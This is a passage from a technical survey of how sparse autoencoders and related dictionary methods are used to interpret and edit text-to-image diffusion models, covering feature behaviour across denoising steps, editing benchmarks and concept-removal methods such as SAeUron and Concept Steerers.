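Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on updates from layer 18 of FLUX, and showed that some of its features could change images. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied the same model in more detail in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream of Schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its update.

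With the standard recipe, over 99% of the features in Shabalin and colleagues' SAEs were dead, with or without the extra loss term. The SAEs could still explain more than 60% of the variance with fewer than 1,000 live features. Most of the variation in FLUX's activations lies along a few dozen directions, so an SAE can score well by describing only those. After Shabalin and colleagues whitened the activations, fewer than 30% of the features were dead.

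They blame the concentration of variance, the less common of the two causes that Simon and colleagues identified. But whitening also removes the average activation, so it would have helped with the other cause too. Subtracting the average from each entry and dividing by its standard deviation worked about as well. This result doesn't show which cause was responsible, because in FLUX the directions with the most variance largely coincide with single entries, so rescaling the entries would also even out the variance across those directions.

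Shabalin and colleagues also tried a dictionary made of actual activations. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) introduced this method for language models. ITDA goes through a set of activations and approximates each one using the dictionary built so far. If the error is above a threshold, it adds that activation to the dictionary. The threshold therefore determines the dictionary's size.

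ITDA has no trained encoder. Its original form uses matching pursuit, which chooses one entry at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. The dog example shows why this can help. Suppose the activation is now (4, 0, 1), with grass but no red. The earlier simple encoder gives "dog" a coefficient of 4, "fur" 1.6 and "grass" 1. It keeps "dog" and "fur", so the reconstruction is (4.96, 0, −1.28), which is far from the activation.

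"Fur" scored well only because its direction overlaps with "dog"'s. Matching pursuit would select "dog" first and subtract (4, 0, 0), leaving (0, 0, 1). "Grass" now scores 1 and "fur" scores −0.8, so matching pursuit selects "grass" next, and the reconstruction is exact. Training an SAE's encoder can prevent some of these mistakes, but the encoder computes all its coefficients at once, so it can't adjust one based on another.

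Leask and colleagues built ITDA dictionaries in about 1% of the time it takes to train an SAE. On Pythia language models, ITDA's reconstructions were about as good as those of SAEs or slightly worse, but on Gemma 2 they were much worse. In FLUX, however, Shabalin and colleagues found that ITDA generally gave better reconstructions than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size. They scored the reconstructions with a squared correlation, which ignores errors in a reconstruction's overall size, so their figures aren't comparable with the percentages for SDXL Turbo.

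Researchers can trace every ITDA entry back to its source, which in FLUX is one patch of one generated image. The source gives them a starting point for naming the entry. But an entry is a complete activation, containing everything the network represented about that patch, so researchers can't tell from the source which of the patch's properties matter when the entry helps to rebuild another activation.

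To compare the methods, Shabalin and colleagues had the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash describe what each feature's top images had in common and then judge whether individual images fitted the description. SAE features and ITDA entries scored about the same. Neurons generally scored lower, although a few scored exceptionally high.

When the researchers looked at the features themselves, they found that ITDA entries usually stood for colours, textures or regions of the image, while SAE features more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. The scores did not reflect this difference, because a description like "blue areas" can be as accurate as "hats" and get the same score. But it is much less useful to someone who wants to add a hat to a picture of a person.

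Adding an SAE feature to FLUX's activations often changed the generated image in the way suggested by the images that activate the feature most strongly, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, an anime-style feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suspect that features in later layers have little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related to them.

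## How do features change between the first and last denoising steps?

A diffusion model uses the same layers at every denoising step, from almost pure noise to a nearly finished picture. Making one image in 50 steps therefore produces a series of 50 activations for each image position at each layer, called a trajectory. A feature that is active where a book will appear might represent a rough rectangle at step 1 and printed pages at step 40. An SAE trained on a single step can't show this change, and one trained on all the steps together may mix the two meanings.

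### Predicting the layout from the first step

Tinaz and colleagues trained their separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of denoising on cross-attention updates recorded while Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images from 200,000 prompts. They recorded three cross-attention blocks, one at the bottleneck and one on either side of it, at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. They included the passes with and without the prompt, which makes 18 combinations of block, step and pass.

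Each feature already had a list of object names, based on the objects it overlapped with in finished images. Tinaz and colleagues used these lists to predict where an object from the prompt, such as a church, would appear:

1. At each image position, they took the most active features and looked up their object names.
2. They converted the names to Word2Vec vectors, which are similar for words with similar meanings, and combined them into one vector for the position.
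3. They compared this vector with the one for "church" and marked the position if the two were similar enough.

For 5,000 new prompts, they compared the marked areas with outlines that vision models drew on the finished images. With only bottleneck activations from the first step, the average IoU was about 0.26. Two 100-pixel areas that share 41 pixels would get that score, so the match is rough. A high score by chance is also more likely when objects are large. In the DAAM test, which used different images, marking the whole picture scored 0.20.

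For a prompt about men walking on dirt with palm trees behind them, the features already gave the approximate positions of the men and the trees when the model's first estimate of the final image showed nothing recognisable. This is earlier than the depth probes had suggested, since those improved most over the first five of 15 steps.

Accuracy rose until the middle step and then levelled off, partly because the vision models' outlines were often less accurate than the predictions by the last step. The features also became more specific. At the middle step, the predicted outline of a church included its doors and windows. At the last step it left them out, probably because those positions now had their own features. Across the whole dictionary, from the first step to the last, the names on each feature's list became more alike (average similarity rose from 0.59 to 0.66), and the lists of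 different features became less alike (average similarity fell from 0.43 to 0.34).

### What an edit can change at each stage

To find out when the layout stops being adjustable, Tinaz and colleagues tried to force an object into one quarter of the picture. They changed the bottleneck update at every position, using the features whose lists included the object's name:

inside the quarter: new update = update + β · (sum of the object's feature directions)

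elsewhere: new update = update − (sum of the object's feature directions)

They did this for ten objects and all four quarters, and used a segmentation network to check where each object ended up. For style, they added one feature at every position, choosing features for cartoons, paintings, and sea and sand. They tested the style edits on 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the words on the feature's list.

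| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS after style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (first 40% of denoising) | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle (next 40%) | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final (last 20%) | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Layout edits tried to put an object in a chosen quarter of the image, where it would land 25% of the time by chance. Compared with that rate, the edits worked well in the early steps, slightly in the middle and not at all at the end. In one middle-stage attempt to move a large book to the top left, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner turned into a book.

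Style edits in the early stage rearranged the picture without giving it the style. In the middle stage, they produced a cartoon look or a sandy texture and left the objects in place. In the final stage, they changed only small details of texture. The success rates make the early and final edits look better than they were, because any rise in CLIP similarity counted as a success, so an edit with a random effect would succeed about half the time.

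The layout comparison also has a weakness, because Tinaz and colleagues set the edit strength β to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage. They multiplied β by the size of the SAE's coefficients at each position, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but weaker edits may explain some of the drop from 80% to 35%. They suspect the early edits needed so much strength because side connections carry information around the bottleneck, and because they didn't edit the pass without the prompt.

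Style features are also hard to match between steps. Each step had its own dictionary, so the middle-stage "cartoon" feature had no exact counterpart at the first step, and Tinaz and colleagues instead used the feature with the most similar list of names. In an earlier workshop version, they noticed that early style edits changed line patterns and edge directions. They suggested that an early feature labelled "books" might represent book-like shapes rather than books. The labels come from finished images, so they describe what later appears where a feature is active, which may differ from what the network represents there at the first step.

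The layout is therefore partly predictable at the first step but still easy to change. These experiments tested only three stages, so they don't show exactly when it becomes fixed. Measurements suggest that it also takes shape early in newer models. *CAST* (2026) measured the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the model's estimate of the final image at every step. The similarity rose steeply and then levelled off, with the bend after 11% of denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. The estimates already showed the main layout by then. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) examined activations and found that the outlines of large objects became stable in the middle and later layers of Stable Diffusion 2 after 20 to 30% of the process. Neither measurement tests whether an edit could still move an object.

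### Giving the autoencoder the step number

Separate dictionaries multiply quickly, and their features have no common numbering. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, used one SAE for all steps and adjusted its input according to the step t:

adjusted activation = activation · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

For example, if a layer's activations were three times as large at early steps as at later ones, a scale of −2/3 at the early steps would make them the same size. A small network calculates the scale and shift. Its starting weights come from the part of the diffusion transformer that already adjusts activations to the step.

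Huang and colleagues trained one such SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer, using 80,000 captioned photographs with noise added. They also trained on a random sixteenth of the image positions. The table gives the results on 500 new images, averaged over the layers. Cosine similarity, unlike the squared error, does not depend on the activations' lengths.

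| Method | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Ordinary SAE, sampled positions | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE, sampled positions | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Information about the denoising step reduced the squared error by about a fifth. Most of the improvement in cosine similarity came from sampling positions, which is unrelated to time. The SAEs also kept 5% of their features active, which would be about 3,700 in a dictionary of 73,728, while Tinaz and colleagues kept at most 20. Having that many active features makes good reconstruction much easier but leaves far more features to interpret.

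Replacing a layer's activations with TIDE's reconstructions worsened the generated images more in early layers. When Huang and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 4, FID rose from 7.30 to 10.49. It rose only to 7.34 when they replaced those at the last layer, where no later layers could amplify the error.

They also claim that the features form a hierarchy, with spatial properties such as "near" and "shadow", classes such as "eagle", and details such as "beak". The evidence is a set of examples from the second-to-last layer. The examples show that the layer contains several kinds of information, but not how many features belong to each kind, whether "eagle" is built from "beak", or whether the kinds appear at different times.

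The first version of *TIDE* (2025) reported that its sparse features changed abruptly at the denoising step where contours formed. Huang and colleagues took this as evidence that the model works from coarse structure to fine detail. The 2026 version omits this analysis. The first version also describes a training term that penalises differences between neighbouring steps, which may partly explain any stability in TIDE's features over time.

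### Separating what is new at each step

Much of an activation is left over from the step before. If a dog is already in place at step 20, the activations at step 30 will still contain information about it, and an SAE will spend features on describing it again. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, removed the predictable part before training. Their method, ReSAE, uses updates from the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six steps, about ten apart:

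1. Rescale the activations at each step so that every entry has the same average and spread.
2. For each pair of neighbouring steps and each image position, fit a linear formula that predicts the later activation aᵢ from the earlier one: predicted aᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ.
3. Subtract the prediction to get the residual, rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).
4. Join the first activation and the five residuals into one long vector, and train a single SAE on these vectors.
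5. Convert each feature's decoder direction back into a direction for every step, by applying the same linear formulas in order.

Suppose one entry of the activation has the values 0, 4, 2 and 1 at four steps, and the formula predicts that each value will be half the previous one. The residuals after the first step are 4, 0 and 0. An SAE trained on the original values has to reconstruct three nonzero numbers, while ReSAE has to reconstruct only the 4, which comes from the one step where the value differed from the prediction.

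In Stable Diffusion, the linear formulas alone explained 67% of the variance in the later activations. Yeung and colleagues compared ReSAE with an SAE trained on whole trajectories without the subtraction. In ReSAE, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between steps, compared with 4% in the other SAE. This measure depends on the linear formulas, and the gap shrank to 59% versus 37% when they used plain differences between steps instead.

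One experiment tested whether the features show when something changed. For each of 290 pairs of prompts, it switched from one prompt to the other during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. A linear classifier then predicted when the switch happened from the change in the SAE's coefficients, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The experiment repeated this test on separate SAEs for each step, trained on the residuals, and on one ordinary dictionary shared by all steps.

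| | ReSAE | Whole trajectories, no subtraction | Separate SAE per step | One shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one feature across steps | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Explained variance, activations | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Explained variance, residuals | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Switch time correct, all features | 45% | 31% | 63% | 35% |
| Switch time correct, five features | 40% | 33% | 42% | 32% |

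The separate SAEs did best when all features were used, because each feature belongs to one step and so reveals the time. But they can't show that a feature at one step continues as a particular feature at the next. ReSAE can, and Yeung and colleagues used this to find when a switch happened without training a classifier. They took the five features whose coefficients changed most and checked when those features have their main effect. This gave the right time for 60% of the switches, compared with 25%, no better than chance, for the SAE trained without subtraction.

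One of ReSAE's late features was most active on images of necklaces on display busts, which suggests that information about specific objects can still enter late in denoising, after the layout has formed. Of the eight late features that Yeung and colleagues selected by a fixed rule, though, it was the only one whose top six images all showed the same kind of object.

ReSAE is better at showing when an edit happened than what kind of edit it was. Five features were barely better than chance at distinguishing between kinds of edit, such as a change of colour and a change of pose. Yeung and colleagues also do not determine whether the features cause the changes they correspond to.

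A repeat of the timing test on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images of a given class of object, compared ReSAE with a TIDE-style SAE. Using five features, ReSAE correctly identified when the class was switched in 62% of cases and the TIDE-style SAE in 54%, where chance was 33%. ReSAE's advantage disappeared when the classifier couldn't use the overall size of the change.

### Can one dictionary serve every step?

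These results seem to conflict with those of Surkov and colleagues, who trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo's single step. Those SAEs still reconstructed activations well throughout SDXL's 20 steps. Surkov and colleagues also found that the features active at one step were largely the same as those at the step before.

Most of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different things. Explained variance doesn't show whether a dictionary uses the same features at every step, and comparing neighbouring steps can miss a gradual change. Suppose five features represent a horse, and every ten steps a new feature replaces one of the original five. Neighbouring steps always share at least four features, but after 50 steps none of the original five remain.

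Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, found a milder version of this in SDXL. They trained one dictionary on four blocks and all 50 steps, and it explained about 60% of the variance. For each concept, they compared the five most important features at every step with those at the first step. The average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising in the down.2.1 block, and it also fell in the other three blocks. A single dictionary can therefore reconstruct every step even though the features that represent a concept change. Part of this drift may come from the SAE, because its encoder adds a learned, step-dependent amount to each feature.

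The models also differ in how much they produce in the first step. SDXL Turbo has to generate the layout, colours and textures in a single step, so the activations used to train a dictionary on that step cover all three. The first of Stable Diffusion's 50 steps mainly settles the layout, and a dictionary trained only on that step may lack features for style. Surkov and colleagues point out that in SDXL Turbo, composition comes before material and style across the blocks of the network, instead of across the steps as usual.

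Both orders seem to be present in SDXL. Lei and Yao found that a concept's activity shifted from down.2.1 towards mid.0 and up.0.1 during denoising, although down.2.1 still contributed the most for most concepts. Surkov and colleagues added features during different parts of denoising and found that those from up.0.1, the "style" block, began to have an effect later than those from down.2.1, the "composition" block. A feature learned from one step can therefore work at other steps, but whether it changes the image depends on when it is added.

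## How well do individual features work as editing controls?

To edit an image with an SAE feature, a researcher has to choose the feature, then decide where to add it and how strongly. Adding it is the easy part. At each image position, in the block where the SAE was trained, the edit is

new activation = activation + α · M · d

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, M is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, and α is the strength. A negative α subtracts the feature. Surkov and colleagues give every decoder direction a length of 1, so the vector they add has length |α|. The later layers then process the altered activations to finish the image, and their attention can spread the change outside the region.

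Choosing the feature is harder, because a dictionary contains thousands of entries and most have no name. One solution is to compare an image that has the wanted property with one that doesn't. In the example of moving features from a pig to a bunny, Surkov and colleagues averaged each feature's coefficient over the positions that show the animal, and divided it by the total for all features. The difference score of feature i is

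scoreᵢ = sᵢ(pig) / Σ s(pig) − sᵢ(bunny) / Σ s(bunny)

Suppose the coefficients add up to 60 in each image. A snout feature that averages 6 in the pig and 0 in the bunny scores 0.10. An eye feature that averages 12 in both scores 0, although it is more active than the snout feature. A long-ear feature that averages 0 in the pig and 9 in the bunny scores −0.15. The edit adds features typical of the pig and subtracts features typical of the bunny.

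### Features, neurons and whole activations

Surkov and colleagues used this score in RIEBench, their feature-transfer benchmark, which covers nine kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing the content, pose, colour, material, background or style. Its prompt pairs come from PIEBench, an older image-editing benchmark. SDXL Turbo generated both images of a pair from the same noise, and a segmentation network marked the relevant part of each. Surkov and colleagues checked the first 50 pairs of each kind by hand and discarded those with a missing property or a wrong mask. That left 296 pairs, 20 to 47 for each kind of edit.

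They compared SAE features with two alternatives. The first transferred neurons, chosen by a similar ranking from the 51,200 in each block. The second, a form of activation steering, used no features. It added the pig's entire block updates and subtracted the bunny's.

SAE features outperformed both neurons and activation steering in eight of the nine kinds of edit. For the same change in the image, measured by LPIPS, they brought it closer to the new prompt. The exception was deleting an object, where the object sometimes just moved to another place.

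Plain activation steering was still highly effective. At a strength of 1, transferring more SAE features brought the results closer to those of steering. We should expect this, because adding all of a block's active features amounts to adding the SAE's reconstruction of the whole update. The advantage of features is that an editor can transfer only a few of them to make smaller, more selective changes.

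To make the bunny more like a pig in RIEBench, though, the researchers first needed a matching picture of a pig. Someone who can already generate the picture they want may have little use for the edit. Xu and colleagues tested features without such a picture, using their method of finding features with a text query.

### One feature chosen by a text query

Xu and colleagues' method, D-Scope, matches the query to the image patches that activate each feature. For an edit, they subtract a second phrase from the query, as in "red dress" minus "dress", and the second phrase depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a closed rose bud and the edit should open it, they subtract "rose bud" from "rose in full bloom". The search returns a single feature, and the edit adds its direction at every denoising step:

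new activation = activation + ρ · R(t) · M · d

R(t) is the typical length of an activation at step t, so a strength ρ of 0.2 adds a vector a fifth as long as a typical activation.

Xu and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 cases, with 100 changes each tested in ten scenes. The changes cover colour, material, texture, local appearance, and state or shape, such as opening an umbrella. In half of the scenes the prompt leaves the property open, and in the other half it asks for something incompatible, such as a green dress when the edit should produce a red one. They measured success as the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and the edited region, and side effects as the LPIPS distance between the original and edited images outside that region.

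They compared the single feature with a dense direction. To compute this direction, they generated a second image from a rewritten prompt, such as one that asks for a red dress, and subtracted the region's average activation in the original image from its average in the second. This is a demanding standard because the direction is computed using an image that already has the wanted change. They also scored the second image itself to see how well rewriting the prompt works as an edit.

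The table gives results for two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and for SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint was distilled from. For each model, the feature results come from the best of 15 dictionaries.

| Model | Edit | Rise in similarity | LPIPS outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | One feature | 0.0334 | 0.166 |
| SANA-Sprint | Dense direction | 0.0388 | 0.147 |
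| SANA-Sprint | Rewritten prompt | 0.0379 | 0.393 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | One feature | 0.0226 | 0.054 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Dense direction | 0.0290 | 0.060 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Rewritten prompt | 0.0364 | 0.290 |
| SANA | One feature | 0.0300 | 0.242 |
| SANA | Dense direction | 0.0348 | 0.219 |
| SANA | Rewritten prompt | 0.0393 | 0.421 |

A single feature achieved 86% of the dense direction's gain in SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78% in Nitro-1-PixArt. Averaged over all 15 dictionaries, it achieved 79% in SANA-Sprint, 82% in SANA and 69% in Nitro-1-PixArt. Removing the subtraction from the query reduced the average gain from 0.0306 to 0.0218 in SANA-Sprint, but only from 0.0199 to 0.0179 in Nitro-1-PixArt. The subtraction had no consistent effect on changes outside the region, although in SANA it made them larger with all 15 dictionaries.

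These gains are probably higher than a user would get. For each case, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths, kept the image with the highest SigLIP 2 score, and reported results using that same score. They had also used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature. The best of ten attempts will tend to score above zero even if the edit's effects are random, and the benchmark has no random feature for comparison. Choosing the strength this way also ignores damage elsewhere in the picture. In one example, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the region without improving the match to the query.

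The dense direction benefited from the same choice of strength, so the percentages are more reliable than the gains. Colours and textures were fairly easy to change with one feature, while state and shape were harder.

### How many features does a concept need?

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, learned the link between features and named concepts from examples. They trained an SAE on bottleneck activations in models that each generate one type of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches. Then, for each concept, they trained a linear map from the SAE's coefficients s to a shift in the activation:

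shift = W · s + b

The training goal was nearly the same caption-matching one that Kwon and colleagues used to learn shifts in h-space. The features with the largest weights in W should then be the most relevant ones. For the edit, He and colleagues kept only the top feature:

shift = α · sᵢ · wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the column of W that belongs to feature i. The edit's coefficient comes from the SAE and its direction comes from the new training, so the edit doesn't use the feature's decoder direction.

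To measure side effects, He and colleagues defined the editing precision ratio (EPR):

EPR = average change in the target attribute's score / average change in the other attributes' scores

EPR divides the change in the target attribute by the average change in unrelated attributes. On 32 celebrity faces per attribute, CASL's smile edit had an EPR of 4.47, compared with 3.36 for SwiftEdit, the best of five other editing methods. CASL also scored highest for big noses, youth, beards and blond hair, but by only 0.03 to 0.13, while its own scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.2. Its EPR for big noses was 1.06, so the edit changed the average unrelated attribute almost as much as the nose.

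The ratio has two weaknesses as a measure of success. It counts changes in either direction, so an edit that made people frown could get a high score for "smiling". It also doesn't measure the size of the edit, so a barely visible change can have the same ratio as a large one.

He and colleagues also tested how well the top features identify an attribute. Using one feature, a linear classifier could tell whether a face had the attribute in 66% to 76% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. With 16 features, accuracy rose to between 82% and 99%, so the information about each attribute was spread over several features. However, editing with more than one feature also changed other things about the face and made the EPR worse, especially at high strengths.

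Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, chose the number of features automatically. The method ranks features by a difference score, computed inside the outlines of objects, that compares images of one kind of object with images of others. It then looks for the shortest list of top features that lets a linear classifier find the object with at least 95% of the accuracy it gets from the whole dictionary.

ESSI chooses the strength of each edit using a second classifier, trained on the raw activations. To insert a dog, it uses the weakest edit after which this classifier labels at least 95% of the positions in the region as dog. To remove one, it uses the weakest edit after which the classifier still labels at most 5% of the dog's positions as dog. Neither search requires generating images, but both check only the block that the edit changes, so later blocks could still undo the edit.

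### Inserting and removing the same object

A feature that represents dogs should be useful for both adding and removing a dog. Baker tested the same features on both tasks for 20 kinds of object, using Surkov and colleagues' SAE for the down.2.1 block of SDXL Turbo.

The removal score averages how often a classifier no longer finds the object in 50 images that should contain it and how often it still recognises the objects in 950 other images. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The insertion score is the EPR.

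Baker compared ESSI with CASL and with SAeUron, a 2025 removal method by Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja that tries many feature counts and strengths on generated images. Two other methods for choosing features, adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing, come from research on language models. In the table, "automatic" means the classifier set the strength. "Searched" means Baker tried several removal strengths on generated images, kept the best, and reversed its sign for insertion.

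| Method | Removal, automatic | Removal, searched | Insertion, automatic | Insertion, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.994 | 2.641 |
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.592 | 2.476 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.481 | 2.520 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.860 | 1.882 |
| CASL | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.536 | 0.510 |

SAeUron was the best at removal. With searched strengths, it removed the object from 94% of the images, compared with 83% for ESSI. ESSI had the highest single insertion score, which it reached with a searched strength, but it came third with automatic strengths.

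Baker's main argument for ESSI is that it needs little computation. Choosing the features for one concept takes about 28 trillion arithmetic operations, roughly 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron needs. But ESSI's best scores also depend on a search for the editing strength, which takes another 30,600 trillion operations. The total is only about eight times smaller than SAeUron's.

The averages hide large differences between objects. With searched strengths, ESSI's features for sandwiches had a perfect removal score of 1.000. When Baker used them to insert sandwiches, the EPR was 0.897, so the classifier's score for "sandwich" changed less than its scores for other objects did on average. The features for people worked for insertion, with a score of 2.601, but their removal score of 0.510 was about the same as doing nothing. Success at one task is therefore poor evidence that a set of features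 will work for the other.

CASL probably scored low because its edit multiplies the feature's current coefficient, so the edit adds nothing when the feature is inactive. CASL's insertion score was exactly 0 for 13 of the 20 objects. He and colleagues may not have run into this problem because they mostly edited faces, which already have a mouth to turn into a smile. Baker also had to guess some of CASL's training settings, so better tuning might raise its scores.

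In preliminary tests, features from down.2.1 worked better than those from the other blocks at both tasks. This is evidence that the block's features have strong effects even though RIEBench's automatic selection rarely chose them.

Xu and colleagues tried removing artistic styles in SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, with one feature per style. They chose each style's feature using a difference score that compared that style with nine others. Wherever the feature was more active than a set threshold, they multiplied its coefficient by a negative number. As a control, they repeated the edit with the feature for a different style.

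When the edit used the feature for the image's own style, a classifier stopped recognising that style in 53.8% of the SANA-Sprint images and 44.0% of the Nitro-1-PixArt images. With the wrong style's feature, the figures were 3.5% and 1.2%. The choice of feature therefore clearly mattered, which the text-query benchmark could not show because it had no such control. But about half of the images kept their style even with the right feature, and success depended on both the style and the model. The edit removed mosaics well in SANA-Sprint but had little effect on neon lines, while the reverse was true in Nitro-1-PixArt.

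### Painting with features

People can also choose features and strengths by eye. Surkov and colleagues built SAEPaint, an app in which the user picks a block and a feature, draws a region on the image, and sets the strength. SDXL Turbo then regenerates the image with the feature added or subtracted in that region. Paint with Ember, a similar tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, lets users paint concepts onto a canvas.

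Working by hand avoids some of the problems with automatic selection, because the user can see when a feature has no effect and try another one, or move it to a place where it fits the scene better. Using this approach, Surkov and colleagues found that features from up.0.0 were good at changing local details when the surroundings were suitable. But people tend to save the edits that worked, so a gallery of painted images provides little evidence of how often the features fail.

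### Steering through the text encoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, left the denoising network alone and trained an SAE on the text encoder's vectors. To steer an image, the user describes a concept in a few words, such as "winter". The SAE finds the features of that phrase, and the edit adds them to the prompt's vectors:

new prompt vectors = prompt vectors + λ · (sum of the phrase's features, each multiplied by its coefficient)

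A positive λ strengthens the concept, and a negative one weakens it. The user doesn't need to search for a feature, because the phrase supplies a set of them. Many image generators use the same few text encoders, so one SAE can work with several models. Kim and Ghadiyaram used the method with Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL Turbo and FLUX.

Their main test was removing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found nudity, both for the method and for a negative prompt, which uses guidance to push the image away from a list of words. The adversarial prompts contain odd or meaningless text that makes the model produce nudity anyway, and the figures for these prompts are averages over four sets.

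| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17.8% | 87.1% |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 27.0% |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.3% |

On ordinary prompts, the negative prompt did almost as well as the SAE edit. Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained their SAE on these prompts, so the adversarial prompts, which were not in its training data, are a fairer test, and on those the edit had a large advantage. The edit added only 0.14 seconds per image. When 22 people compared 50 harmless images with their steered versions, they preferred the two about equally often (44.9% and 44.7%).

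It is less clear how much the individual features contributed. The weighted sum of a phrase's features is approximately the phrase's own vector minus a constant offset, so adding that vector directly, without an SAE, might work about as well. The main comparisons don't test this.

The method also can't restrict an edit to one part of the picture. At high strengths, it sometimes changes objects that should stay the same. For example, when Kim and Ghadiyaram added "winter" to a picture of a tree with a bench, the style of the bench changed too. *Sparse Relaxed-Lasso Steering* (2026) criticises text-encoder methods for choosing features by rules of thumb and setting the strength by hand. It replaces both with an optimisation problem that finds a sparse set of features automatically.

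### Compared with changing the prompt

The most obvious way to edit a picture is to change the prompt, for example by adding "red dress". In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, this raised the similarity to the query more than a single feature did in all three models, even though the benchmark allowed ten attempts at setting the feature's strength. The difference was small in SANA-Sprint and large in Nitro-1-PixArt. But the new prompt also changed the rest of the picture 1.7 to 5.3 times as much as the feature did.

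The main advantage of features is therefore control over where a change happens and how strong it is. Without changing the prompt or the starting noise, the user can mark one dress among several and gradually strengthen its colour. Part of this control comes from the mask rather than the feature. With the same mask, the dense direction also changed the surroundings much less than a new prompt did, and in two of the three models it changed them less than the feature did.

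Features can also help block adversarial prompts that get around a negative prompt. Concept Steerers often did this by changing the vectors that the prompt's words produce.

Prompting does not require a dictionary of features or a search for a suitable one. It is also better suited to changes that involve several parts of a picture. Opening an umbrella, for example, changes its outline, what it hides and often how a person holds it, and a single feature did poorly on this kind of edit. Users can also prompt for something that no feature in the dictionary represents.

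Neither RIEBench nor Xu and colleagues' benchmark compares features with a stronger competitor, image-editing models such as FLUX.1 Kontext, which change an existing picture according to a written instruction. If these models can turn one dress red without changing the rest of the scene, features would lose much of their practical advantage, except where the user wants to adjust the strength of an edit gradually or can't describe the change in words.

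## Why do edits fail even when the right feature has been found?

Removing an object is one of the hardest tests of a feature because the whole object has to go while the rest of the picture stays the same. Making a dress slightly redder counts as partial success, but removing only half a dog does not. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are good at locating objects but much worse at removing them. In response, some researchers have trained better features, while others use features only to find the object and make the edit another way.

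### Multiplying a feature by a negative number

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one on a block that affects styles and one on a block that affects objects. Each has a dictionary of 20,480 features and covers all the denoising steps. To find the features for "dog", for example, they compared images of dogs with other images, using the same kind of difference score as RIEBench. They kept only features with extremely high scores, which gave one feature per style at each step and an average of 1.9 per object.

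Wherever a chosen feature is more active than usual, the edit changes its coefficient:

new coefficient = γ · μ · old coefficient

Here μ is the feature's average coefficient in images of the concept, and γ is a negative number. Suppose the first entry of an activation stands for "dog" and the third for "grass", and a patch showing the dog has the activation (4, 0, 1). If μ is 2 and γ is −5, the edit changes the activation to (−40, 0, 1).

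Cywiński and Deja tested this on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects in 50 styles that comes with a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. Classifiers check whether the target is gone and everything else is still recognisable.

| Target | Target removed | Other concepts of the same kind kept | Concepts of the other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

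The last column measures whether objects survive when the edit removes a style, and whether styles survive when it removes an object. SAeUron was the best of ten methods at removing styles and the second best at removing objects, behind SalUn, which changes the model's weights.

Objects also needed stronger edits than styles, with values of γ down to −30, while −1 worked for every style. An earlier experiment by Cywiński and Deja suggests why. Switching off the whole style block almost removed the style, while switching off the object block damaged the objects but left them visible. Information about the object must therefore reach the picture by other routes too, so the edit has to push the later layers away from the object rather than only withhold the block's contribution.

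Styles are easier to remove with some methods but not others. *Empty SPACE* (2026) found that making cross-attention weights sparse helped most with removing styles and nudity, while objects and celebrities could often be removed without it.

### Tying a concept to one feature

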